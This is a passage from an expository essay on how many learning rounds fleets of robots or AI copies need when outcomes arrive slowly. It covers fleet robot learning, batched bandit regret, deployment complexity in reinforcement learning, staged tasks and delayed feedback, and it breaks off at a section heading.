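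In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a method called Collective Experience Learning on up to 96 robots. People trained the starting policy with demonstrations and corrections. After that, they only labelled each trial a success or a failure and reset the scene. For the moments before each failure, the training program found similar moments in successful trials by any robot in the fleet and gave more weight to the actions that followed in those trials. The paper leaves open whether the gains would continue in much larger fleets.

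The hardest task was packing a phone, its charger, its case and a manual into a box, which took two to three minutes. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets supplied more data. Yu and colleagues tested each resulting policy 120 times on two robots that had not collected any of the data.

| Robots in training | Success rate | Failures in 120 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 79.2% | 25 |
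| 4 | 50.8% | 59 |
| 8 | 70.8% | 35 |
| 16 | 86.7% | 16 |
| 32 | 92.5% | 9 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 6 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 2 |

The improvement from 16 robots to 96 is 11.7 points, about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The last step, from 64 to 96, could easily be luck. Training with a small fleet can clearly make the policy worse. The drop with four robots is too large to put down to chance, and phone charging, another of the five tasks, fell from 60% to 40% with two. The policy also got worse with eight robots, but that drop is small enough to be chance.

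Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets had too few successful trials to match the variety of failures. An earlier stage of the study, in which people corrected the robots, gives this explanation some support. With one robot, success fell from 15.8% to 0.8% at phone charging and from 63.3% to 1.7% at stool assembly. With four robots, the rates were 59.2% and 80%. The policy trained on one robot with one human operator had apparently learned habits that failed on other robots. Success at stool assembly was no better with eight robots than with four, and it fell back to 63.3% with 16, perhaps because people could not supervise so many robots well.

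The study can't separate the gain in coverage from the gain in precision, because the amount of data and the number of different robots rose together. Running 16 robots for six times as long would have helped separate them. The number of training processes and the store of successful trials they could draw on also grew with the fleet, so some of the improvement may have come from more computing.

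How the training program used the data mattered at least as much as fleet size. With 16 robots, removing the search for moments similar to the failures lowered success at phone packing from 86.7% to 64.2%. That drop is nearly twice the gain from adding 80 robots.

A larger fleet also has to keep working when some of its robots stop. In the 96-robot run, a fault interrupted one or more robots every 22 minutes on average. The system restarted only the affected robots, and the fleet lost 1.3% of its working time. Yu and colleagues calculate that if every fault had stopped the whole fleet for five minutes, 96 robots would have been available 81% of the time, and a fleet of 1,024, with many more faults, only 29%.

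The robots also worked *asynchronously*, each starting its next trial without waiting for the others. Yu and colleagues calculated from the recorded times that the fleet would have completed only 33% as many trials if every robot had needed to finish one before each update. Faults explain a small part of the loss, but robots also took different lengths of time to finish trials and to start again after a reset.

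In a test with 16 robots, sending the fleet new weights every 500 training steps led to 86.7% success at phone packing, compared with 75% for every 100 steps and 80% for every 1,500. Yu and colleagues suggest that the robots gathered too little experience with each version at the shortest interval and used outdated versions for too long at the longest. The difference between 500 and 1,500 steps could be due to chance, so the evidence against the longest interval is weaker than the evidence against the shortest.

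Both studies tested throughput only with outcomes that arrived within minutes. The 96-robot run produced 9,834 trials in about seven hours. If each outcome had taken 30 days to arrive, none would have been known when the run ended.

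## How many rounds are needed when options can be tried side by side

A learning problem's serial depth is the smallest number of rounds it needs. The minimum learning time is this depth multiplied by the latency, however large the fleet is. With 30-day outcomes, a problem of depth one takes at least a month, and a problem of depth twelve takes at least about a year.

The number of rounds needed depends on the goal. Suppose an operator has 100 sales pitches and only wants to know which one sells best. One round is enough, because the copies can try all 100 at once, as often as necessary, and the operator can pick the winner when the outcomes arrive. But 99% of the customers in that test hear a pitch that isn't the best. If the lost sales matter, extra rounds help because the operator can use the outcomes of each round to drop bad pitches before the next.

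### Bandits and regret

Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A learner has K options, each with an unknown average payoff, and T trials in which to choose among them. *Regret* is the payoff the learner loses by not choosing the best option every time:

regret = T × (average payoff of the best option) − (sum of the average payoffs of the options chosen)

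If one pitch succeeds with 60% of customers and another with 50%, using the worse one 1,000 times adds 100 sales to the regret. Because the formula uses averages, a lucky or unlucky run does not change that number.

Much of the theory assumes that the learner sees each outcome before the next trial. That is rarely possible in medicine, for example, where doctors test treatments on groups of patients instead of waiting for each patient's result. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, worked out what a learner loses by working in M rounds:

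worst-case regret ≈ √K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

The worst case is the set of payoffs that is hardest for the learner. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors in K and T. The table also leaves out √K, so its figures are useful for comparing numbers of rounds but don't predict actual losses.

| Rounds | Exponent of T | Regret for 1,000,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
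| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | about 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | about 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | about 1,250 |
| One trial at a time | 1/2 | 1,000 |

Five rounds come within 25% of fully sequential learning. If outcomes take 30 days, the five rounds take five months, plus about 20 days for the fleet to start a million trials at 50,000 a day. The operator settles on a pitch after four months, because the last round only uses the winner. Waiting for each outcome before starting the next trial would take 82,000 years.

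The number of rounds needed grows extremely slowly with the number of trials, T. The regret with M rounds is T^(1/(2^(M+1) − 2)) times the regret of sequential learning, and each extra round roughly halves that exponent. For a trillion trials, six rounds are therefore enough to come within 25% of the regret of sequential learning. About log log T rounds are enough to match sequential learning, and Gao and colleagues proved that no method can do so with substantially fewer.

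### Elimination in rounds

The method that achieves this is simple. In every round but the last, the copies try each remaining option equally often. At the end of the round, the operator drops every option whose average payoff trails the leader's by at least:

√(γ × ln(TK)/τ)

Here τ is the number of times the copies have tried each remaining option so far, and γ sets how cautious the operator is. In the last round, all copies use the option with the highest average.

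Gao and colleagues proved their guarantee for γ of at least 12 but used 1 in their simulations. With γ = 1, two pitches and a million trials, their formula for the round sizes gives this schedule:

| Round | Trials in the round | Trials so far | Lead needed to drop the weaker pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 15 points |
| 2 | 42,900 | 44,200 | 2.6 points |
| 3 | 218,500 | 262,600 | 1.1 points |
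| 4 | 377,800 | 640,400 | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 359,600 | 1,000,000 | All copies use the leader |

Later rounds can be larger because any worse option that survives is only slightly worse. A pitch that trails by just under 15 points may survive the first round. Half the customers in the second round then hear it, which loses about 3,300 sales. The third round is five times as large, but a pitch that reaches it probably trails by no more than about 2.6 points, which loses about 2,800 sales.

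The same reasoning produces the exponent in the formula. After t trials, the surviving options trail the best by at most about 1/√t, leaving out constants. If t_m is the number of trials completed by the end of round m, that round loses at most about t_m/√t_(m−1). *Batched Nonparametric Bandits via k-Nearest Neighbor UCB* (2025) explains that round sizes should be chosen so that no single round dominates the total loss, because otherwise moving trials out of the worst round would reduce the total. If every round loses the same amount, a, then t_1 = a and t_m = a√t_(m−1), so the second round ends at a^(3/2), the third at a^(7/4) and the last at a^(2 − 2^(1−M)). Since the last round must end at T, a = T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

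Equal rounds work much worse. If one pitch trails by 10 points, the first of five equal rounds has 200,000 trials and loses 10,000 sales before any outcome arrives. *A General Framework for Sequential Decision-Making under Adaptivity Constraints* (Xiong, Wang and Yang, 2023) studies equal rounds for a broad class of tasks with several steps. Its regret bound grows roughly as √T + T/M for T trials in M rounds, so a million trials would need about 1,000 equal rounds to bring the second term down to the size of the first.

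Gao and colleagues also ran simulations with 50,000 trials and three options, one with an average payoff of 0.6 and two with 0.5. Four rounds seemed enough to perform nearly as well as a standard algorithm that learned after every trial, and the schedule with growing rounds usually had the lowest regret.

The small first round may be hard to arrange. A fleet that starts 50,000 trials a day starts the round's 1,250 in 36 minutes and then waits 30 days for the outcomes. If customers keep arriving, the copies have to serve 1.5 million of them during the wait, and the regret calculated here does not include the sales lost through that delay.

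### A stricter standard

Worst-case regret doesn't show how much a schedule loses when the options are easy to tell apart. Suppose two pitches have success rates of 60% and 50%. Using the same rule, a learner that saw every outcome immediately would drop the worse pitch after about 1,450 trials of each, losing 145 sales. On the five-round schedule, the worse pitch usually survives the first round, because a 10-point lead is too small to rule it out at that stage. It then stays in use for the whole second round, bringing the loss to about 2,200 sales. That is 15 times the sequential loss, but it doesn't affect the worst case, because other gaps in success rate lead to even larger losses.

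A stricter standard compares the learner with the best sequential method for the actual gaps between the options. Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, give an elimination method whose regret is at most about:

T^(1/M) × ln T × (sum of 1/Δ over the worse options)

Here Δ is how much worse an option is than the best one. Without the factor T^(1/M), this would be the best possible sequential regret, up to a constant. For a million trials, the factor is 16 with five rounds and 2.7 with 14 (about log T). About log T rounds are therefore enough to meet the stricter standard, and Gao and colleagues proved that at least about log T/log log T are necessary.

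The extra rounds limit how long the learner keeps trying an option after there is enough evidence to drop it. The gap is not known in advance, so a round may end just before there is enough evidence, and the learner then has to keep trying the option until the end of the next round. If each round ends at 2.7 times as many trials as the one before, the learner runs at most 2.7 times as many trials as it needed. With the two pitches above, this schedule almost always drops the worse one by 7,200 trials, losing at most 360 sales.

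Fourteen rounds would take 14 months with 30-day outcomes, but the first seven contain only 1,000 trials in total. Those rounds are useful only for catching pitches so bad that an operator can identify them in a few dozen trials. An operator willing to risk up to 500 sales on such pitches could combine the seven rounds into one and finish in eight months.

### Choosing round sizes along the way

Deciding the size of each round after seeing earlier results hardly reduces the number of rounds needed to keep worst-case regret low. The operator must still choose the size before seeing that round's outcomes, and the gap between two options may be just too small to have shown up in earlier rounds. After t trials, a gap of about 1/√t is hard to detect, and using the worse option many times in a large next round would add a lot of regret.

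Gao and colleagues proved that, with M rounds, choosing round sizes along the way can reduce regret by at most a factor of about M², but they didn't know whether a reduction that large was possible. It could be a large gain with two or three rounds, but by five rounds regret is already so close to the sequential limit that there is little left to gain. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) reaches the same conclusion when the payoff is a smooth function of the choice.

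The stricter standard leaves more room for improvement when most options are obviously bad. Suppose one of 100 options always pays 1, another pays 0.99 on average and the other 98 pay nothing. An option's gap is how much less it pays on average than the best one. Gao and colleagues used fixed round sizes, and their bound on regret grows with the number of options divided by the smallest gap, which is 10,000 here. Esfandiari and colleagues chose the sizes along the way, and their bound grows with the sum of 1/gap over the 99 worse options, which is 198. Once their method drops the 98 useless options, it makes the next round smaller than it would be with all 100. Both bounds are upper limits, so the real difference in regret may be smaller.

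Not knowing how hard a problem is can also hurt results more when there are few rounds. Jiang and Ma (2025), in *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits*, studied *contextual bandits*, in which the best option depends on the situation. For instance, a sales agent may know the size of a customer's company before choosing between two pitches. The problem is harder when the two pitches work almost equally well for many customers.

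A learner that updates after every trial can adjust to this difficulty without its regret growing any faster. A learner with few rounds has to choose the size of the first one before it knows how common near-ties are. Jiang and Ma compare it with a learner that has the same number of rounds but knows the difficulty. When the situation is a single number and payoffs change gradually with it, the ratio of the first learner's regret to the second's over a million trials is, by their formulas, about 28 with two rounds, at least 4 with three and at least 1.5 with five, leaving out constants and logarithms. The operator can't avoid this extra regret by choosing round sizes along the way, but it nearly disappears once the number of rounds reaches the order of log log T. An operator who doesn't know the difficulty should therefore be much more reluctant to settle for two or three rounds than one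 who does.

### Learners that share results at intervals

Copies that receive their own outcomes quickly may still share them only occasionally, when the operator updates the weights or the notes. In *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013) studied how much faster k learners can find the best option than one learner, measured by the number of trials each learner needs. Sharing results once, at the end, gives a speed-up of about √k, while learners that never share get no speed-up because each has to solve the whole problem alone.

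With 10,000 copies and 1,000 options, the method of Hillel and colleagues gives each copy a random list of 60 options. Each copy spends half its trials looking for the best option on its list and the other half measuring that option's reward. About 600 copies have the overall best option on their lists, and at least 200 of them should identify it. The copies then report their choices and measurements. The operator ignores any option that 100 or fewer copies chose and picks the one with the highest average reward from the rest. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, each copy needs about a hundredth as many trials as a single learner would.

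With only one exchange, no method can do better in general. Hillel and colleagues proved this with a case in which all but two of n options give no reward, and the two good ones are so similar that telling them apart takes about n trials. A single learner can find the pair in about n trials and compare them in another n. If each of k copies has only n/√k trials, its chance of finding a good option is about 1/√k. About √k copies therefore succeed, and each has at most n/√k trials left to test what it found. Together they can give the good options about n trials, which is barely enough, so they would fail with fewer trials each. The other copies have plenty of trials left but don't know which options to test.

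More exchanges solve this problem by directing every copy to the promising options. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, found that when the learners know their number of trials in advance, R − 1 exchanges give a speed-up of about k^((R−1)/R). For 10,000 copies, again leaving out logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Exchanges | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
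| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | about 460 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 4 | about 1,600 |
| 9 | about 4,000 |

A few rounds bring most of the practical benefit, but getting close to the full k-fold speedup from k copies takes more rounds as k grows. Tao and colleagues proved that the number of rounds needed is at least of the order of ln k/ln ln k. Their own method takes about ln k rounds, which is nine for 10,000 copies. If the copies must instead continue until they reach a set level of confidence, the number of rounds depends on the gap between the best two options. In Hillel and colleagues' method, halving that gap adds about one round.

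These studies let each learner adjust to its own outcomes between exchanges, which a copy waiting 30 days for each outcome can't do. But Tao and colleagues found that adjusting this way makes little difference when there are fewer options than learners. Their method doesn't use it at that stage, and instead the copies divide their trials equally among the remaining options. This part of the theory therefore applies to slow outcomes too. In four such rounds of 30 days each, 10,000 copies could narrow 10,000 options to 1,000, then 100, then 10 and then one.

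The learners do not have to share much. In *Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Limited Communication* (Agarwal, Aggarwal and Azizzadenesheli, 2021), each of N learners shares only the name of the best option it knows, about log T times in all. Each learner's regret is at most about √((K/N + N)T). For 100 learners and 10,000 options, that is about a seventh of the usual √(KT) for one learner. With that many options, adding learners beyond 100 raises the bound, probably because each has to check the others' suggestions as well as its own share of the options.

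### What these results assume

The figure of five rounds assumes that each option's average payoff never changes. If payoffs can change in any way, Esfandiari and colleagues prove that matching sequential learning takes at least about √(T/K) rounds for T trials and K options. For a million trials and two options, that is about 700 rounds, or 58 years if each outcome takes 30 days. Payoffs in real markets seldom change in the worst possible way, so an operator whose customers' tastes drift slowly should need far fewer rounds. But the elimination method would be a poor choice even with slow drift, because it never returns to an option it has dropped.

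The theory also assumes independent trials. If conditions in one week hurt the best pitch more than the others, the operator may eliminate that pitch with great confidence. Spreading a round over several weeks would reduce that risk but make the round longer.

The options also have to be known at the start, but there can be many of them. If each option is a combination of d measurable features and its payoff is a weighted sum of them, Esfandiari and colleagues' algorithm needs only about log T rounds, even with infinitely many options. *Batched Stochastic Bandit for Nondegenerate Functions* (2024) proves that about log log T rounds are enough for a class of well-behaved payoff functions over a continuous range of choices, but its regret bound contains a factor that doubles with each added dimension. An operator could use the result to set a price and a delivery time together. The guarantee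 is far too weak to be useful for a model with billions of weights, so the small number of rounds needed to choose a sales pitch does not carry over to training a policy from scratch.

Finally, any copy must be able to try any option from the first day. A sales agent can open a conversation with any of 100 pitches, but it can't test ways of renewing a contract until a customer has signed one.

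## How many rounds are needed when each stage depends on the last

A task is like a combination lock when each stage can be reached only by completing the one before it. Suppose a lock has 100 stages, each with ten choices, only one of which is right. A wrong choice ends the trial, and the outcome shows how far the trial got. Copies that start with no knowledge can't learn anything about stage two until one of them gets past stage one.

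A single copy that makes one trial at a time will open the lock after about 450 trials, because it makes 4.5 wrong guesses per stage on average. Ten copies can try all ten choices for the next stage at once, so they need at most 100 rounds. With a million trials per round, the copies can try all million combinations for the next six stages, and one copy will get through all six. In the next round, every copy repeats those six choices and tries a different combination for the six stages after them, so the lock opens after about 17 rounds.

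With ten choices per stage, N blind trials reach about log₁₀ N stages past what the copies already know. A billion trials per round reach nine more stages each round and open the lock in about 12 rounds. If outcomes take 30 days, increasing the number of trials per round from a million to a billion shortens the learning time from 17 months to a year.

### What better guesses are worth

Now suppose the model has learned enough from similar locks to guess right half the time at each stage. A trial gets through 20 more stages with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. With a million trials per round, the copies therefore advance about 20 stages at a time and open the lock in about five rounds. Blind copies would need 10²⁰ trials per round to do as well, a hundred trillion times as many.

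If p is the chance that a guess is right, the progress in each round is about:

stages per round ≈ ln N / ln(1/p)

The table shows roughly how many rounds the 100-stage lock takes.

| Chance that a guess is right | 1,000 trials per round | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (blind) | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| 25% | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Improving the guesses from blind to 50% accurate saves 12 rounds with a million trials, while a thousandfold increase in trials saves five. Training before release, notes from earlier work and records of how people did the task can all improve the guesses.

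A model can do well on average across the stages and still do badly at one of them. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of making the right choice at one stage, that stage alone takes about one full round of a million trials. The copies also have to vary their guesses, as with the unusual sales pitch.

### Deployment complexity

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a similar limit holds for a broad class of problems. They define *deployment complexity* as the number of rounds, which they call deployments, that an operator needs to find a nearly optimal policy when each round has N trials.

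The *horizon* H is the number of steps in a trial. At each step, the copy sees its situation and chooses an action, and together these determine the reward and the probabilities of what happens next. The *dimension* d is the number of features that describe each combination of situation and action. Rewards and probabilities are weighted sums of these features, and the learner has to discover the weights. An algorithm counts as successful only if it works on every problem of this kind.

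A *deterministic* policy always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A learner limited to such policies needs at least about dH deployments, even if it can run unlimited trials in each. In the example that proves this, the learner already knows the path through the stages, but one of the (d − 1)(H − 1) exits along the path is slightly better than the others. Each deployment tests only one exit, because a deterministic policy takes the same one every time. The learner therefore needs more than (d − 1)(H − 1)/2 deployments to find the best exit reliably, which is about 445 for ten choices and 100 stages.

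An operator can test many exits at once by spreading a mixture of policies over the fleet. If the learner can use any policies it likes, including random ones, the minimum falls to the order of:

H/⌈log_d(NH)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The example behind this bound is almost the same as the lock. At each level only one of d situations leads on, and the only reward worth finding is near the end. The chance that any of N trials gets L levels further in one deployment is at most N/d^(L−1). Huang and colleagues choose L = ⌈log_d(NH)⌉ + 1, which makes this chance at most 1/H. If the learner has no more than (H − 2)/(2⌈log_d(NH)⌉) deployments, it may well never reach the end, and its final policy falls short with probability at least 1/(2e), or about 18%.

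By this formula, six deployments are too few with ten choices, 100 steps and a million trials per deployment, and four are too few with a billion trials. The lock takes 17 and 12 rounds respectively, many more than the formula rules out, but both calculations reflect the same limit, which Huang and colleagues describe as an "information boundary". A learner that knows too little about one stage can't find a policy that explores far beyond it, so each deployment moves the boundary forward by only about log_d(NH) stages.

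The theorem requires N to be *polynomial*, meaning that it can grow as a fixed power of d, H and the required accuracy, but not exponentially with the number of stages. If N could grow exponentially, one deployment would be enough. The copies could try every combination at once, or they could act at random and the operator could use probability ratios like those for stale data to calculate how any other policy would have done. For the lock, that would take about 10¹⁰⁰ trials, and a fleet that starts 50,000 a day would need more than 10⁹² years to run them.

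### Exploring one stage at a time

Huang and colleagues also give algorithms that come close to these minimums. Once the copies can reliably reach a stage, they use one or more deployments to collect enough data there to prepare for the next stage. With deterministic policies, the number of deployments is a constant times dH, plus one. The constant can be as low as 2, but a larger one greatly reduces the number of trials. For ten features, 100 steps and an error of at most 0.1, raising it from 2 to 6 cuts the trials per deployment from about 10²⁸ to 10¹⁶, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. No fleet could run even the smaller number, so these algorithms are useful mainly as proof that the minimum number of deployments can't be much higher.

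If each deployment can use a mixture of policies, H deployments are enough, one for each stage. Before each deployment, the algorithm uses data from earlier stages to assemble policies that together cover all the features of the next stage. This works only if some policy can reach each combination of features often enough. Huang and colleagues measure this with a reachability coefficient, and halving it makes one term in the total number of trials 16,384 times as large.

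Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, combined the cost of exploring stages with the cost of choosing among known options. They studied problems with a limited list of situations and A possible actions. To keep regret close to that of sequential learning over T trials, a learner needs at least about this many rounds:

H/log_A T + log log T

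The second term is the same as for bandits, and the first is the number of rounds needed to learn how the stages connect. For 100 stages, ten actions and a million trials, the terms are about 17 and 4, ignoring constants. Zhang and colleagues also give a method that needs about H + log log T rounds.

Having too few rounds can increase regret much more when the starting situation changes. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) proves that regret can be at least on the order of dHT/B, where T is the total amount of interaction and B is the number of rounds. In the proof, new starting situations appear between rounds. Because the copies choose all their actions at the start of a round, they repeat any mistake until the round ends. This minimum regret is proportional to the number of trials in each round, so splitting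 the same trials into twice as many rounds halves it. Zhang and colleagues start every trial in the same situation, which probably explains why they can keep regret so much smaller.

Methods that rarely change the policy can still need many rounds. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm changes its policy only about dH log T times, but after each trial it checks whether the new data would improve its estimates enough to justify a change. Zhang and colleagues point out, about an earlier method, that this kind of monitoring is sequential even while the policy stays the same. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, the copies would keep using the old policy for a month after the trial that should have triggered a change.

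### Other work that is hard to divide

Mathematicians have found similar limits in *convex optimisation*, the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. An algorithm learns about the function by querying it at chosen points. Queries sent in the same round are called *parallel*.

Some bowl-shaped (convex) functions have sharp edges, so the slope at one point can be a poor guide to the slope nearby. For these functions, *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) proves that making any polynomial number of queries per round gives no significant advantage over making one until the algorithm has used about n^(1/3) rounds, where n is the number of dimensions. With a billion dimensions, that is about 1,000 rounds.

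The mathematician Arkadi Nemirovski, who began this line of research in the early 1990s, studied a related problem in which a sequential algorithm needs about d ln(1/ε) queries to come within ε of a function's lowest value in d dimensions. According to *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018), he conjectured that K parallel queries per round could reduce the number of rounds only by a factor of about ln K. If he is right, a million queries per round would cut the number of rounds by a factor of about 14, and a billion by about 21.

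These results are weak evidence about language models, whose training is not a convex problem and is unlikely to be the worst case. Li and colleagues used very large batches and reached their target on mathematics problems in only six updates. Their model had already learned much before that training began, so it may have needed only a small change.

A task can also have many parts without needing many rounds. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) studies how to train one predictor that works for each of k groups, such as the patients of k hospitals. If a perfect predictor exists, collecting all the data in one round takes about dk/ε examples, where d measures how complex the predictor may be and ε is the allowed error. Collecting it over four rounds takes about (d√k + k)/ε. With 10,000 groups and a complex predictor, four rounds can need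 as little as a hundredth of the data that one round does. With about log k rounds, the number of examples is close to the minimum.

The learner uses the extra rounds to find out where it needs more data. In one example, most groups are easy, a few are harder and one is very hard. The learner can take a small sample from every group, a larger one from those it still gets wrong and a very large one from the hardest group. It can sample any group from the start, so with enough data it could finish in one round. If no perfect predictor exists, the best method that Haghtalab and colleagues found takes about √k rounds for k groups, or about 100 rounds for 10,000 groups.

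### How a task can need fewer rounds

The minimums for staged tasks describe the hardest problems in each class. Many real tasks are easier, partly because the same lesson may apply at several stages. If the rules are the same at every step, the minimum found by Huang and colleagues falls from about H deployments to about the smaller of d and H, ignoring logarithmic factors. A task with 100 steps (H) but only ten features (d) could then take far fewer than 100 rounds. Constant rules still leave some difficulty, because some situations appear only late in a trial. In the video game Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, a new player has to clear most of the bricks before practising with a nearly empty wall.

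Copies can sometimes enter a task midway. If they could start the lock at any stage, ten trials at each of the 100 stages would reveal the whole combination in one round. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) studies a learner that can ask about any situation and action directly and receive the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what happens next. This learner needs only one round for problems with a fixed number of steps.

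Some problems without a fixed end still need at least about log log d rounds, where d is the number of features, as long as the number of questions is polynomial in d. Even for a billion features, log log d is only between 3 and 5, depending on the base of the logarithm. This is only a lower bound, and Johnson and colleagues do not show that so few rounds are enough. Huang and colleagues accept that a good spread of starting points could reduce the number of deployments, but they don't assume one because many tasks lack it. For example, an operator can't easily start a copy with a customer's trust built over ten years, though it can start one with a half-finished program.

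A copy may also learn during a trial. The bounds of Huang and colleagues already allow for this, since the policies they cover can use everything that has happened earlier in the same trial. Learning within a trial doesn't help in their example because the copy can't go back after a wrong choice. If it could retry each stage, it would open the lock in a single trial after about 550 attempts. Retries are common in programming, where a failed test does little harm and gives an answer immediately, but a lawyer who files the wrong claim may not get another chance.

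An operator can have different copies practise different stages at the same time. Some copies could practise renewing contracts with customers whom human staff had signed, while others practised winning new customers. One round could cover both skills, and a second could test them together. Simulators can also provide this practice if they are accurate enough. But separate practice can mislead if an earlier choice changes what the later stage requires. For example, customers who signed because of a discount may need a different renewal offer from those who signed because they liked the product.

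### A treatment, a company and a research programme

Huang and colleagues use medical treatment as an example of the moving boundary. If one stage of a treatment doesn't work, patients may refuse to continue, leaving too few to show what works at the next stage. How much this matters depends on how many patients stay after a poor choice.

Suppose a treatment has four stages with ten options at each. The best option at each stage keeps 80% of patients and the others keep 20%. If 10,000 patients receive options at random, about 176 reach the fourth stage, or about 18 per option. That could be enough to find a clearly better option, so all four stages might need only one round.

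One round would not be enough if the best fourth option depended on having received the best option at every earlier stage, because only about five of the 10,000 patients would have received all three and stayed. In a second round, the doctors could give every patient the best options for the first three stages. About 5,100 patients would then reach the fourth stage, or about 512 for each option. This treatment therefore needs two rounds, fewer than its number of stages.

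Existing medical records could save a round, but only if they include the right choices. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who always treats a certain kind of patient the same way. Even unlimited records from that doctor may not reveal the best treatment for those patients.

A company whose second product depends on the success of its first is more like the lock. Suppose 1,000 copies each start a company, each product takes a year to succeed or fail, and one first product in ten wins enough customers to support a second. After a year, 100 copies can launch second products. The other 900 can start again with first products that worked for those 100. If half of the 900 succeed, another 450 copies can launch second products at the start of the third year.

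Running more copies in the first year would allow more second products to be tested in the second year, but none of those tests could produce a result before the second year ended. The 900 late starters might also do worse than expected, because they would compete with the companies they had imitated. The operator could skip the first stage by buying companies that already have customers. The copies could then test second products from the first day, as long as customers reacted as they would if the copies had built the company themselves.

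A research programme is harder still if each experiment depends on the last result. Suppose an experiment takes a month and has ten possible results, each calling for a different next experiment. If researchers can list all the follow-ups in advance, copies could run them at the same time instead of waiting for each result. Covering every possible path through seven steps would then take one month and about 1.1 million experiments.

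Good predictions would do almost as well with far fewer experiments. The copies could guess the current experiment's result and run the next experiment at the same time, then do the same for the one after that. Every experiment after the first wrong guess is wasted. If half the guesses are right, the programme advances by two experiments a month on average, and if 90% are right, it advances by ten. At 90%, a programme of 100 experiments would take about 10 months instead of 100.

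That shortcut works only if an experiment needs nothing from the previous one except knowledge of its result. If it needs a molecule the previous experiment produces, or an idea nobody would have had without the previous result, it can't start early. 100 such experiments in a row take 100 months, however many copies work on them.

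## Whether an update must wait for the slowest outcome

In counting rounds so far, we have assumed that a round ends only when all its outcomes are in. But outcomes seldom arrive together. One customer may buy within an hour and another after two months, and the operator could update the policy long before the second sale. If early updates were as good as late ones, a fleet could learn as quickly as its fastest outcomes arrive.

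An operator can wait for every outcome, update on whatever has arrived, or wait a fixed time and then correct for what is missing. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* (Yang, Zhan and Li, 2020) describes the choice as a dilemma for companies that predict which ad clicks will lead to a sale. Waiting gives accurate results, but the model falls behind changes in what customers want. Updating at once keeps the model current but trains it on incomplete results.

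### When a late outcome matters

A late outcome is worth waiting for if it carries information that the early ones lack. Suppose a payment system reports 70% of results at once and the rest a month later, and chance alone decides which results come late, so the early results are a fair sample. Leaving out the late ones makes an estimate less precise, but a fleet can make up for that by running 43% more trials. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives the general rule that if the delay is unrelated to the result and a share q of results arrives in time, learning takes about 1/q times as many trials.

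Delays are usually related to results. Gigli and Stella (2024) point out that in online marketing, a decision not to buy usually leaves no record, while a sale does. If no sale has been recorded by day 10, the customer may have decided not to buy or may still buy later. Gaikwad measured how much this matters in about 16 million clicks recorded by the advertising company Criteo, where sales could follow up to 30 days after a click. Knowing whether a customer had bought within 12 hours removed about 45% of the uncertainty about whether that customer would buy at all. The rest of the information arrived over the following weeks.

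### Two sales approaches with different delays

Suppose approach A closes 30% of sales, all of them by day 5, and approach B closes 50%, all on day 60. The copies try each approach on 100 customers. On day 10, A's recorded success rate is 30% and B's is 0%. Half of B's apparent failures are what *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) calls "fake negatives", trials that count as failures only because their success has not happened yet.

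Running more copies makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 100 customers per approach, A's lead is about 6.5 times its standard error, and with 10,000 it is 65 times. Suppose a fleet starts 50,000 trials a day and its operator moves every copy to A on day 10. The fleet will start 2.5 million more trials before B's first sales arrive on day 60, and using A for those trials will lose about 500,000 sales. An operator who stops tracking trials after ten days will never discover the mistake.

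Leaving out the pending trials doesn't help, because every trial that remains is a sale. A would then have a success rate of 100% and B would have no data. Another method that Yang and colleagues describe counts every trial as a failure at first and adds a success when a sale comes in. By day 60 this gives B a rate of 33% (one success for every two failures) and A a rate of 23%. The rates are wrong but the order is right. On day 10, though, the record would still show 23% for A and 0% for B.

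How long the operator must wait depends on the decision. Choosing correctly between A and B means waiting until day 60, when every outcome is in. But improving A doesn't require B's outcomes, so the operator can compare two versions of A after five days, as long as both close their sales that quickly.

The same problem appears with larger samples in Gaikwad's simulations. Methods that dropped pending cases or counted them as failures stopped improving at an error rate about 2.5 percentage points above the best possible, even with 6,400 examples. Two methods that corrected for the delay kept approaching the best possible rate, but the simulation supplied the true delay pattern, which an operator would have to estimate.

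In another simulation, results became more accurate with time, but a longer wait left fewer usable examples before a deadline. With no wait, the error was 6.8 points above the best possible. That gap fell almost to zero with a moderate wait, then grew again with a longer one. Gaikwad could not test this on the Criteo clicks, because those records already contain every final result.

### Correcting for the missing outcomes

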